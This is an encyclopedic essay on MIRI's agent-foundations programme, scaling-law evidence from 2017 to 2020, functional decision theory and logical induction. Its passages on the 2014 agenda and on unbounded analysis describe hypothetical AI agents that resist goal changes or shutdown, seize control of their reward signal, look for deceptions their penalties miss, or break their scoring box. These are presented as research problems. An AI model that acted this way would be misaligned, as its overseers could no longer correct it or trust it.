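# MIRI's agent-foundations research and its distance from empirical machine learning, 2013 to 2020

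## MIRI, agent foundations and the first evidence of scaling

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, that tries to prevent human extinction from artificial intelligence more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. At first the founders wanted to bring about such systems as quickly as they could, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky gave up that assumption, and around 2003 the institute turned to what researchers now call alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue what people would want them to pursue.

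The institute has changed its approach to that problem several times. According to a strategy update from its chief executive, from about 2006 to 2012 MIRI mainly built communities that cared about existential risk and reasoning well, including the one around the blog LessWrong. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations and on giving the young alignment field outside MIRI a good start. In 2017–2020 it moved its "primary focus" to a new set of engineering-heavy research directions, and in 2023 it put policy and communications first. The history on MIRI's website differs slightly, dating the foundational mathematics from 2013 to 2018 and describing the engineering-heavy work of 2017 as "in addition to" the existing programme. The two accounts are compatible if the mathematics continued while most of the new effort went elsewhere, and MIRI was still supporting both programmes on a smaller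 scale in 2021 and 2022. The difference matters because most of the evidence about scaling appeared after 2017, when by either account MIRI was no longer doing only mathematics.

### Ideal reasoners and trained networks

Agent foundations is the mainly mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner and decision-maker should work. One typical question is what probability a reasoner should assign to a very distant digit of pi being a 7. Logic already determines the digit, but a reasoner that has not done the calculation does not know it and may have to act anyway. Standard probability theory is little help because it assumes that the reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its knowledge. A good answer would apply to any reasoner, whether engineers programmed it by hand or trained it on data. MIRI later described this kind of work as deconfusion, meaning research that makes it possible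 to think about a topic without talking nonsense.

Over the same years, machine learning researchers took the opposite, empirical approach to intelligence by training neural networks on examples. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its parameters, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed rule and passes the outcome on. The parameters start out random, so the first outputs are useless. The standard way to improve the parameters is gradient descent. The computer runs the network on some examples, measures the error and calculates, for all the parameters at once, whether a slightly higher or lower value of each would have reduced the error. It then moves each parameter a tiny distance in the better direction and repeats the process, hundreds of thousands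 of times in a long training run. Engineers choose the shape of the network, the data and the measure of error, but they do not write the rules that the trained network follows and usually could not state them.

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Researchers usually score it by its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a large body of text. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero.

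### What a scaling law is

A scaling law is a formula that predicts this loss from the size of the model, the amount of data or the amount of computation. The best-known ones come from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, who worked mostly at OpenAI. For a model with N parameters and as much data as it can use, they found

L(N) = (K / N)^0.076

where L is the loss and K is a constant, about 8.8 × 10¹³ in their experiments. (They left the parameters that encode the vocabulary out of N, which made the trend much cleaner.) Take a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The formula gives a loss of about 2.30, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 10% on the correct token, as a geometric average. With 3 billion parameters the loss is about 2.19 and the probability roughly 11%. The ratio between the two losses is 2^−0.076, or 0.95, and it is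 the same wherever one starts, so every doubling of the model takes 5% off the loss.

The loss follows the same form for data and computation, with exponents of 0.095 for the number of tokens and 0.050 for optimally allocated computation. Each law holds only when nothing else limits performance. A model eight times larger needs about five times the data to make full use of its extra size. The constants depend on how text is tokenized, and Kaplan and colleagues gave them no deeper meaning. They also noted that the curves must flatten eventually, since the loss cannot reach zero, though they saw no sign of this at the largest sizes they tried.

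Under such a law, each doubling of the parameters reduces the loss by only 5%, so halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. But the improvement is predictable, which is unusual in research. A laboratory that can afford a model a hundred times larger can calculate beforehand that the loss will drop by about 30%, but not which abilities the lower loss will bring, because the formula has no term for abilities such as arithmetic or translation.

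A scaling law is therefore a much weaker claim than the scaling hypothesis. In his 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen set out the strong form, which holds that once researchers have a network design that scales, they need only train ever larger versions of it for ever more sophisticated behaviour to emerge. Someone in 2020 could accept every curve in Kaplan and colleagues' paper and still doubt that scale would be enough.

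### The public evidence, 2017 to 2020

Very little evidence of scaling had been published before the end of 2017. Machine-learning researchers generally believed that more data and larger models would help, but few had measured the effect. When a team at the Chinese company Baidu looked for earlier experiments on how error falls with data, it found only a few. Banko and Brill had tested a narrow language task in 2001 on parts of a billion-word corpus. Amodei and colleagues had varied the training data of one speech recogniser in 2016, with the model's size fixed. Sun and colleagues had done something similar for images in 2017 and concluded that accuracy grew with the logarithm of the data, which is a different curve. There was even less evidence on model size. According to *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), researchers had studied how larger networks perform but had not found a formula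 to predict how much the error will change.

In December 2017 the Baidu team published its own measurements in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017). The team took strong existing models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and cut each training set into portions, each about twice the size of the one before. It then found the model size that best fitted each portion and plotted the error. In all four fields the error fell as a power of the amount of data. Theory had mostly predicted an exponent of −0.5 or −1, but the measured exponents were much closer to zero, at about −0.13 for translation, −0.07 for word-level language models and −0.30 for speech, and no existing theory explained them. The finding with the widest implications was that better architectures lowered the whole curve without changing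 its steepness, and networks with quite different internal structure improved at almost the same rate. The work took roughly 50 years of processor time, so few academic groups and no small nonprofit could easily have repeated it.

In May 2018 OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, published *AI and compute*. It estimated the computation behind well-known results and found that the largest training runs had doubled in size every 3.4 months since 2012, growing by a factor of more than 300,000. *AI and compute* did not measure how much the added computation improved results, but it briefly noted that in many fields more computation "seems to lead predictably to better performance". It also listed important results that had needed very little computation, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind every GPT model. A reader in 2018 could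 reasonably have concluded that money was going into large experiments without concluding that their size made them work.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. OpenAI called it a "direct scale-up" of an earlier model, with more than ten times the parameters (1.5 billion) and more than ten times the data. GPT-2 had been trained only to predict the next word of web pages, yet it could answer questions, summarise and translate to some degree. In the technical paper, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) reported that performance across tasks rose in proportion to the logarithm of the model's size. OpenAI expected more computation and data to help further. The scores were still weak. GPT-2 got 4% right on one set of factual questions, and OpenAI called its results on such tasks far from the state of the art.

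Kaplan and colleagues published the formulas in January 2020. They trained transformers of very different sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, and found trends that in some cases spanned more than seven orders of magnitude. Varying the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss. They also calculated that most of a growing computing budget should go into larger models. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this advice led to models such as GPT-3.

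GPT-3 followed in May 2020. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters and tested whether they could pick up a task from examples in their input, with no further training. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the largest model answered 64.3% correctly with no examples and 71.2% with several. The second figure matched the best systems other researchers had trained for the task under the same conditions. On most tasks performance rose fairly smoothly with size, and larger models generally made better use of the examples. The models still failed at some tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

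The trend that got the most attention in 2018, the doubling of computation every 3.4 months, slowed down almost at once. By the estimates in Gwern's essay, GPT-3 took only about twice the computation of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of 2017. Had the doubling continued at the same rate, the largest run of mid-2020 would have been several hundred times bigger. The relation between model size and loss, which got less attention in 2018, held as models grew another hundredfold.

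MIRI cannot reasonably be faulted for neglecting scaling evidence in 2013–2016, when agent foundations was its main research, because almost none had been published. Large experiments were growing quickly, but even OpenAI did not chart the growth until 2018. Neglect could have been a real mistake only from the end of 2017, and the case that it was is much stronger for 2020 than for 2018.

### The claim and its three links

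If the early AI safety community did give these results less weight than they deserved, explaining this by MIRI's orientation requires three claims, about the problems MIRI chose, the people who did the work, and how they read new results. Any one of these claims could be false even if the other two are true.

The claim about problems is that MIRI chose questions that experiments with trained networks could not help answer, so its researchers had no professional reason to follow those experiments. Documents from the time would support this if they showed that MIRI's reasons for its agenda did not depend on how well large networks performed, or that MIRI expected dangerous AI to come from some other method. They would count against it if they showed that MIRI had considered trained networks and kept its questions for reasons it could state, or had changed its programme as results came in.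 The 2017 shift looks like such a change. By MIRI's account, its leaders had watched trends in the funding and progress of AI projects and had come to fear that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon. Because MIRI gave this account of itself years later, it needs checking against what MIRI wrote in 2017 and 2018.

Another explanation is that too few safety researchers trained models, and those who did not had no feel for what size could do. Evidence for this would be a record of failed attempts to hire machine-learning researchers, or signs that safety researchers who trained models took scaling seriously earlier than colleagues who did not. OpenAI offers some support, since it argued in 2018 from the growth in computation that safety work had to start at once. But plenty of people who trained models for a living were also sceptical. Gwern judged in 2020 that Google Brain and DeepMind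 did not believe in the scaling hypothesis as some of OpenAI's leaders did, and he admitted that he had himself expected the curves to bend before GPT-3. His judgement of the laboratories was an impression based partly on social media, not a survey. But if he was right, experience with training models was not enough to make someone take scaling seriously, and MIRI's shortage of it explains less than it seems to.

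The useful evidence of how safety researchers read these results is what they wrote at the time, because people tend to remember having expected GPT-3. Silence or dismissal in the weeks after a major result would support the claim, provided that well-informed people elsewhere were reacting differently. Prompt and serious discussion would count against it, and there was some. AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI may develop, recorded OpenAI's analysis in *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) one day after it came out. Less than two months later, Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) called the growth "astoundingly fast" and asked how soon such experiments would become too expensive to continue. Neither post came from MIRI, and recording a trend promptly doesn't show that anyone changed their plans because of it. The reactions to GPT-2 and GPT-3 are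 a stronger test, since by then the evidence included working systems and, from January 2020, a formula.

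## The 2014 research agenda and the case for theory before machine learning

MIRI researchers Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote the institute's first research agenda, the technical report *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014). They later revised it as *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Both versions describe six research topics and call a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals.

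Soares and Fallenstein began with an example of the limits of testing. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs through random variation and selection, to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio and amplified a signal from nearby computers. Bird and Layzell would never have seen this in a simulation that included only the features they thought relevant. Soares and Fallenstein expected smarter systems to find stranger solutions, with worse consequences, and concluded that good test results were not enough. People would also need to know exactly what problem a system should solve and why a practical system would solve it. Explaining practical systems would have to wait until someone could build them, but defining the problem could start at once. The agenda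 therefore left trained networks for later, regardless of how capable they became.

### The six topics

Four of the topics make up highly reliable agent design, the largest part of the agenda. One is how a machine should model a world that it is itself part of. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff had described an ideal learner that predicts a sequence of bits one at a time. It considers every computer program that could be producing the bits, gives simpler programs more weight and drops those that predict wrongly. Marcus Hutter extended this to a learner that also acts, called AIXI, which picks the actions it expects to bring the most reward. Neither could run on a real computer, but Soares and Fallenstein objected instead that both learners stand outside the world they are learning about, whereas a real machine is a physical part of its world and can tamper with its own inputs. An agent that gets its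 reward through its observations does best by seizing control of them. If engineers instead gave it a goal about the world, such as making diamond, they would have to identify what counted as diamond in whatever model the machine had built, and do so again after the machine replaced a model based on atoms with one based on quantum physics. Soares and Fallenstein called this problem ontology identification.

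Decision theory studies which action an agent should choose given its beliefs and goals. One difficulty is that a deterministic program will take exactly one action, but to choose well, it has to work out what would happen if it took the others. Soares and Fallenstein thought that no existing theory properly explained how to construct these imaginary cases.

MIRI's researchers also wanted a theory of logical uncertainty, such as a reasoner's uncertainty about a distant digit of pi. One question was which probabilities a reasoner should give to mathematical statements before working on them. Hutter and colleagues had proposed an attractive answer in 2013, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in the same year that no program could even approximate it. MIRI published its best-known result on the subject, logical induction, in 2016.

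The last part of agent design is Vingean reflection, or reasoning about a successor smarter than oneself. A machine that designs a smarter machine cannot check in advance everything its successor will do, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. It has to trust the successor on general grounds. The obvious argument, that its own reasoning is sound and the successor reasons the same way, leads to contradictions in formal logic, for reasons related to Gödel's proof that a sufficiently strong consistent system cannot prove its own consistency.

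Error tolerance concerns systems whose designers have made mistakes. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to resist changes to that goal, so Soares and Fallenstein looked for agents that would accept correction. They used a small test problem in which an agent should shut down when someone presses a button, without trying to cause or prevent the press. Stuart Armstrong had a partial solution to this problem. Soares and Fallenstein argued that a simple penalty for deceiving the operators would not work, since the agent would have a reason to find deceptions that the penalty's definition left out.

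Learning from data plays a large role only in the part on value specification. Nobody can write down a rule that picks out cats in pictures, but people can build a system that learns to recognise them, and Soares and Fallenstein thought that human values would have to be learned from training data in the same way. They worried that if a system's examples of good outcomes all showed happy people, it might learn that people value human-shaped objects with happy expressions and start building puppets. They hoped that an intelligent system could detect such ambiguities and ask about them. A larger network might well detect more of them. But they also argued that understanding what people intended is different from pursuing it. Humans know that sex evolved for reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway. By this argument, a falling loss could show that a network understands people better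 without showing that it will do what they want.

### Why Soares and Fallenstein chose these problems

Soares and Fallenstein chose problems by four criteria. A problem had to be tractable, so that someone could make progress on it immediately. It had to be uncrowded, meaning that few people worked on it and there was a real chance that ordinary AI research would leave it unsolved. They considered methods for proving programs correct crucial, but left them out because many researchers already studied them. A problem also had to be focused specifically on alignment, and it had to be one that people could not safely delegate to a machine.

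In a section on delegation, the first version argued that AI might itself do much of the research on the way to very capable AI, so it made sense to concentrate on whatever humans had to do beforehand. Computer vision and language did not qualify, because a capable system would have reason to improve those abilities and could do so by itself. Making systems accept correction did qualify, because nobody should entrust that task to a system with an incentive to manipulate its designers. Soares and Fallenstein also considered leaving decision theory to a system that makes good enough decisions, confined to areas where people trust them, but they thought people did not yet know enough to be confident even in this indirect plan. People can ask a machine for better approximations to ideal probabilistic reasoning because probability theory already defines the ideal. Before probability theory existed,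 that request would have been much harder to specify.

These criteria support part of the claim that MIRI's choice of problems kept it away from scaling. Because MIRI required uncrowded topics, it avoided the subjects where machine-learning researchers were busiest. The agenda listed vision and language as examples of work to leave to others, and those fields later supplied most of the evidence on scaling. None of the criteria depended directly on how well large networks performed.

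But the agenda did not depend on neural networks failing. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that systems built from poorly understood heuristics might reach superintelligence for reasons nobody quite grasped, and that people would then probably be unable to align them. For a reader who accepted this, impressive results from large networks would mean less time, but would be no reason to drop decision theory. The first version had a section on the possibility that the work would prove irrelevant, a risk they accepted in order to start early. It also said it was crucial for theory to come first, while the slightly more cautious revised version said this only of "certain theoretical insights".

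MIRI's web page for *Agent Foundations* also gave another reason for focusing on basic concepts, which was that little was known about how smarter-than-human systems would work. This reason was sensible in January 2015, but it became weaker each year as large trained networks pulled ahead of other kinds of systems.

### Programming with unlimited computing power

In a 2015 post, *MIRI's Approach*, Soares explained how MIRI found its research problems. The researchers asked what they would still be unable to do if the task were far easier, for example if they had a computer the size of Jupiter and a very simple goal.

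Soares uses chess to show why this helps. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a famous chess-playing machine had to be a hoax, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while no move in chess follows necessarily from the position. The machine was a hoax, but Poe was wrong about chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly. It lists every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on until all possible games have ended. Then it works backwards from the final positions, assuming at each step that the player to move picks the best option. No computer could ever finish this calculation, and the program Deep Blue did not beat the world champion until nearly half a century later. Deep Blue did not examine every game either, but its designers relied on Shannon's idea of searching a tree of moves. In Soares's view, someone who knew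 only what Poe knew was not ready to write a practical chess program.

Soares then distinguished problems that researchers can solve in principle from problems that they could not solve even by brute force. Answering questions about a conversation is solvable in principle. Suppose an indestructible box displays the conversation, asks the questions and scores the answers. A program with enough computing power could go through every possible explanation of the box's behaviour up to some length, keep those that fit so far, and use them to predict which answers will score best. The box has to be indestructible because otherwise the best plan might be to break it open and change the score. Making as much diamond as possible is different, because no box supplies a score. The program would have to identify the carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and nobody knew how to write such a program,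 however powerful the computer.

MIRI worked on problems like the diamond one, which researchers did not know how to solve even by brute force. Soares called deep learning a powerful tool for problems they already knew how to solve that way, and said such problems mattered more for building capable systems than for aligning them. He added that language was nowhere near solved in practice. When OpenAI's language models improved with size a few years later, this was therefore progress on a problem he had deliberately set aside.

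This suggests that evidence about what more computation can achieve has no bearing on MIRI's research, since the researchers had already assumed unlimited computation. The inference is sound for the content of the problems. If the difficulty is that nobody can say where the diamond is in a world-model, lowering the model's loss does not by itself resolve it.

The inference fails for the choice of problems. To judge that a problem was uncrowded, MIRI had to predict what ordinary AI research would leave unsolved, and scaling results are evidence about that. One commenter under *MIRI's Approach* warned that assuming limitless computing power could lead researchers to search in the wrong place. A learner with unlimited resources can use a single, perfectly detailed model of the world, but then has to find carbon atoms in it. A learner with limited resources has to switch between rough and detailed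 models, and can't function without connecting them. The commenter thought that experimental machine learning was best suited to this version of the problem and that AI researchers would solve it in the normal course of their work. If training large networks does produce such world-models, the open question is how to read and use them, which calls for experiments.

Another commenter, jacob_cannell, questioned whether practical intelligence has any neat principles to find. He compared it to computer graphics, where engineers combine many approximations and test them by experiment. Soares replied that the designers of expert systems, programs that reasoned from large collections of hand-written rules, could also have said the world was too messy for theory, until Judea Pearl and others worked out how to represent uncertain knowledge in graphs and made a whole class of improvised methods obsolete.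 jacob_cannell answered that Pearl's methods had replaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were now replacing them nearly everywhere. His argument is the stronger one here, at least about what systems can do. Soares did consider this possibility. He imagined asking a programmer from the future how an AI builds its model of the world, and one possible reply was "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time".

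That reply also exposes a weakness in the strongest statement of the method. According to the article *unbounded analysis*, anyone who cannot solve a problem with infinite computing power definitely cannot solve it with less. This is true of writing a program one understands, but not of obtaining a system that does the job, because training can produce abilities that nobody knows how to program. GPT-2's ability to translate is a small example. By 2018 Soares himself accepted that people could reach human-level AI without understanding it, just as evolution had produced human brains without a model of what it was doing, but he still denied that they could then control what the AI was trying to achieve.

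Scaling evidence also bears on whether the theory would be ready in time. Soares and Fallenstein argued that the theory would help whether smarter-than-human AI arrived in ten years or a hundred. But a theory that takes thirty years to develop is little use for systems that arrive in ten, and anyone estimating the arrival date has to consider how capable larger networks will become.

### A prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy

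The decision-theory part of the agenda shows more concretely what training results can and cannot settle. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) considers an agent who plays a prisoner's dilemma against a perfect psychological twin. The two are in separate rooms, cannot communicate, and know that they reason in exactly the same way.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
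| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 each | Agent $0, twin $1,001,000 |
| Agent defects | Agent $1,001,000, twin $0 | $1,000 each |

In causal decision theory, an agent considers only what her action would cause. Her choice has no effect on the other room, so she treats the twin's choice as fixed. Let q be the probability that the twin cooperates. Cooperating is worth 1,000,000q dollars and defecting is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000 dollars. Defecting is better by $1,000 whatever q is, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, and each leaves with $1,000.

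In functional decision theory, an agent treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best result. Her twin is computing the same function, so the output will be the same in both rooms. She gets $1,000,000 if the function returns "cooperate" and $1,000 if it returns "defect", so she cooperates. In the notation of *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), she picks the d that maximises E[U | do(D̃ = d)], where U is her payoff, D̃ is her decision rule and "do" means that she imagines setting the rule directly. A causal reasoner instead imagines changing only her own act.

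Soares and Fallenstein asked in 2014 what happens if the other player makes the same choice only 98% of the time. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) handles such cases by setting the agent's action and letting the twin match it with probability p. With the payoffs above, cooperating is worth 1,000,000p and defecting is worth 1,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p). At 98%, cooperating is worth $980,000 and defecting is worth $21,000. Cooperating is better as long as p is above 0.5005, but only if the match comes from shared reasoning. A functional decision theorist defects against an unrelated opponent who merely happens to cooperate often.

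A causal decision theorist can accept that cooperating twins end up richer and still think them irrational, arguing that some problems reward irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answered that a problem is fair if the payoffs depend only on what agents do, not on how they decide, and that their theory seems to do best in all fair problems. But they admitted they had no precise definition of fairness.

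Yudkowsky and Soares also acknowledged a gap in the theory. If a function returns "cooperate" on some input, it does so by logical necessity, just as 6,288 + 1,048 equals 7,336. The agent must nevertheless imagine that the function returns "defect" and work out what else would be different. They had no satisfactory account of how to do this, and called that the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory. They considered the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. Six years later, *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* still listed something like a formal theory of logical causality as a missing piece.

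No training result could change the arithmetic or fill this gap. If a laboratory ran two copies of a network against each other and they cooperated, it would learn how that network behaves, but not whether cooperating is rational or what it means to suppose that a fixed function had a different output. The same would be true of a network a hundred times larger.

However, training results could change how much the example matters. Soares and Fallenstein cared about it because they expected practical agents to deal with others who predict them imperfectly. They also thought causal reasoning might be good enough to produce a smarter-than-human system that would then make systematically bad choices. Both claims are about real systems, so experiments could measure how well one trained model predicts another and how large p is between two versions of the same model. They could also test whether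 capable models reason causally in such situations at all.

### Deconfusion

MIRI gave its fullest defence of this kind of work in Nate Soares's 2018 post, which several staff members wrote together. By then the institute had already begun its private programme, so the post is partly a retrospective explanation of what the earlier mathematics had been for. Its central idea is deconfusion, which Soares illustrates with infinity. At ten, he was confused about how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and so were the best mathematicians of 1700. At twenty he was not, although he was no cleverer than those mathematicians, because later ones had worked out coherent concepts and passed them on.

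He thought people in 2018 were similarly confused about AI. They could not say precisely what it means for a system to optimise something, or for its designers to aim it at a goal. MIRI's theories were meant to reduce such confusion, so it was no objection that machine-learning researchers did not use them. Logical induction pleased him because it provided a sensible method of assigning probabilities to mathematical facts, which nobody had been able to write down a few years earlier.

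Soares supported this with two comparisons. In Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, people try to land on the Moon before anyone has discovered calculus or Newtonian mechanics. They cannot get there by building better engines, because they do not yet understand what a rocket has to do. The other comparison is with electromagnetism, where Michael Faraday discovered many phenomena, guided by intuitions that he could express only in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell condensed Faraday's work into a few equations that others could learn and build on.

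The comparison with Faraday shows how valuable a formal theory can be, but it fits MIRI less well than Soares suggested, because Maxwell had decades of experiments to formalise. In AI, people training networks were finding the unexplained regularities, such as scaling laws. Someone who took the comparison seriously might have concluded that theorists should study those results closely. Soares regarded contact with an active practical field as a source of ideas, but he said MIRI was not particularly focused on deep neural networks. The rocket comparison is weak for a different reason. It assumes that intelligence has something like Newtonian mechanics to discover, and many critics doubted this.

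Soares also acknowledged that the value of the work depended on timing. If deep learning was already close to human-level AI, he wrote, most of the benefit of MIRI's results would have to come from applying them directly to deep-learning systems. Many at MIRI considered this at least plausible in 2018, but they disagreed about how soon such AI would arrive.

### Four arguments for the same research

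It was often unclear how clearer concepts would make an actual system safer, and critics and supporters sometimes argued about different answers. Rice and Manheim (2022) distinguished four of these answers in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*.

Incidental utility, the most modest claim, holds that the research does some good, but not that it is better than other safety work. Wei Dai, who had proposed an earlier relative of functional decision theory, thought that studying the subject could reveal how flawed decision procedures might make AI systems fail. He also raised the most serious objection, that such research could do net harm by speeding up AI, and gave this as a reason for stopping his own work on decision theory. Against this, Soares argued in his 2018 post that some insights improve safety without adding capability. Interval arithmetic, for instance, puts bounds on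 a computer's rounding errors but doesn't make the computer faster. Soares conceded that MIRI's results might instead resemble probability theory, which helped researchers develop machine learning. As a precaution, MIRI kept most new results private, but this doesn't show that the risk is small.

The other three arguments are much bolder. In each of them, according to Rice and Manheim, highly reliable agent design is the most important kind of safety research and there is no hope of aligning advanced AI without it. The argument from deconfusion is based on the need to understand agency better, even if no exact theory results. Richard Ngo objected that other research, including safety work on machine learning, also reduces confusion and may do so more effectively. This matters for the question of scaling because, if Ngo is right, MIRI could have pursued its own aim by experimenting with networks.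 Soares thought that even major progress in making current systems robust would leave an advanced system of the same type too opaque to align. This responds to people who want more robust networks, but it is a much weaker reply to people who want to study networks in order to understand them.

Supporters of precise specification hope for a theory so exact that engineers could build an intelligent agent from it from the ground up. Abram Demski, by then a researcher at MIRI, expected this to become possible at some point, though he did not say he was working towards it. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher outside MIRI, doubted that a theory of rationality could ever be precise enough to support several further layers of theory. Paul Christiano similarly suspected that the details of good reasoning are messy. Daniel Dewey, who assessed MIRI's work for the funder Open Philanthropy, questioned whether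 even an exact theory would be usable in practice. Yudkowsky had written in 2016 that whatever carried over to a real, safe AI would probably have a very simple core, and that the complicated parts would not carry over. If so, messy details are less of a problem. But a simple core is much less than a design for a complete agent, so his argument supports deconfusion better than precise specification.

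The argument from prediction requires the strongest theory, one that could predict roughly how any AI system will behave, including a trained network that nobody understands. According to Rice and Manheim, precise specification needs a theory that works for at least one advanced system, whereas prediction needs one that works for all of them. They found no MIRI researcher who had made this argument, although some critics seemed to attribute it to MIRI. John Wentworth, another safety researcher, did say that he was working towards such a theory. The doubts about precise specification apply more strongly here, because a theory of every possible agent is harder to find than a theory of one that engineers designed to be understood. Wentworth compared his goal to statistical mechanics. Physicists could in principle calculate everything from quantum mechanics, but in practice they could predict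 little of interest without the simpler theory. The comparison clarifies the goal but does not show that anyone can reach it.

Scaling evidence affects the three arguments differently. It most damages the argument from precise specification, because a laboratory that only has to train a larger network may well finish before anyone has a theory to build from. For the prediction argument, large networks are the obvious test cases, and a researcher who ignored them would be neglecting the subject. For the deconfusion argument, which MIRI's own staff made most often, the evidence mainly implies that less time is available. The staff could therefore have taken every scaling result seriously and carried on with the mathematics, as long as they believed they had time to finish it and then apply it to the systems laboratories were building.

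## Logical induction and how outside reviewers judged it

One question in the 2014 agenda was which probabilities a reasoner should give to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. In September 2016, five MIRI researchers gave a partial answer in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016). The paper describes a computer program that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal mathematical language and keeps revising those probabilities as it runs. MIRI considered this result stronger than its earlier work, so it is a fair test of what the agenda could produce.

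Ordinary probability theory cannot describe uncertainty about mathematical facts that have yet to be worked out, because it requires that if one statement implies another, the second be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. In formal logic, a true statement is implied by every other statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. A perfectly consistent reasoner would then have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, before calculating anything. Over several decades, philosophers and mathematicians had proposed properties that a more realistic reasoner should have. Garrabrant and colleagues listed seventeen of these, not all compatible, and looked for a single condition from which many of the others would follow.

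### Shares, traders and unlimited profit

"Logical Induction" bases its condition for good reasoning on a stock market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price at which it must both buy and sell that share, so a probability of 0.9 means a price of 90 cents. The reasoner posts new prices every day. A separate, slower process publishes theorems. On day n, for example, it might publish everything that has a proof of at most n characters.

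A trader is a program that reads the prices so far and places orders. Garrabrant and colleagues considered only efficient traders, whose running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. They gave an example of one day's orders, which reflect some knowledge of arithmetic and doubt about Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

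| Sentence | Price | Order | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | 90 cents | Buy 4 | −$3.60 |
| 1 + 1 ≠ 2 | 5 cents | Sell 3 | +$0.15 |
| Goldbach's conjecture | 98 cents | Sell 1 | +$0.98 |

The orders cost $2.47. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the trader receives $4 for its first purchase and owes $1 on the conjecture, for a profit of $0.53. If the conjecture is false, the profit is $1.53. The trader gains either way, so the prices were bad.

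A single gain like this does little harm. The reasoner fails only if some trader can make unlimited profit from limited risk. To check this, take every assignment of "true" and "false" to the sentences that the published theorems have not yet ruled out, and work out what the trader's cash and shares would be worth under each. The trader exploits the market if the set of values

W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ)

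has a lower bound but no upper bound, where Tᵢ is the trade on day i, n is any day, and W is any assignment still possible on day n.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 and gains 50 cents every day from then on. A trader can also profit from two sentences that will never be proved or disproved individually, if a theorem shows that at least one of them is true. Ten shares of one at 20 cents and ten of the other at 30 cents cost $5 together, and at least one set must be worth $10.

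A logical inductor is any sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had defended ordinary probability theory in a similar way, arguing that rational people should not accept bets on which they are certain to lose. But a bookmaker who knows a theorem that another person does not can guarantee that person a loss, so only a reasoner that knew all of logic would be safe. Garrabrant and colleagues required protection only against efficient trading programs, and a reasoner with limited knowledge can achieve that.

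### Pricing a digit of pi

Digits of pi that the reasoner can name long before it can compute them illustrate how the condition leads to sensible probabilities. The sentence for day n is that digit number Ack(n, n) of pi is a 7, where Ack is the Ackermann function. This function grows so fast that Ack(n, n) is 3, 7 and 61 for the first three days, but far too long to write out on the fourth.

Suppose the reasoner always prices these sentences at 15 cents. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader that sells a share of each receives 15 cents for each share and pays out $1 on about one in ten. It gains 5 cents a share on average. If the price were always 5 cents, a trader could make the same average profit by buying. Either trader must limit its risk by waiting for proofs to settle earlier bets before placing many more, but it has unlimited time to accumulate profit. The reasoner can avoid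 exploitation only if its price on day n approaches 10 cents as n grows.

The price of each sentence eventually moves to $1 or to zero as the reasoner gets the resources to settle it, and the 10% figure applies before then. That figure also depends on an assumption, which Garrabrant and colleagues did not prove, that no efficient method can pick out a group of these digits of pi in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten. If such a method existed, some trader would use it, and the prices would have to reflect the pattern.

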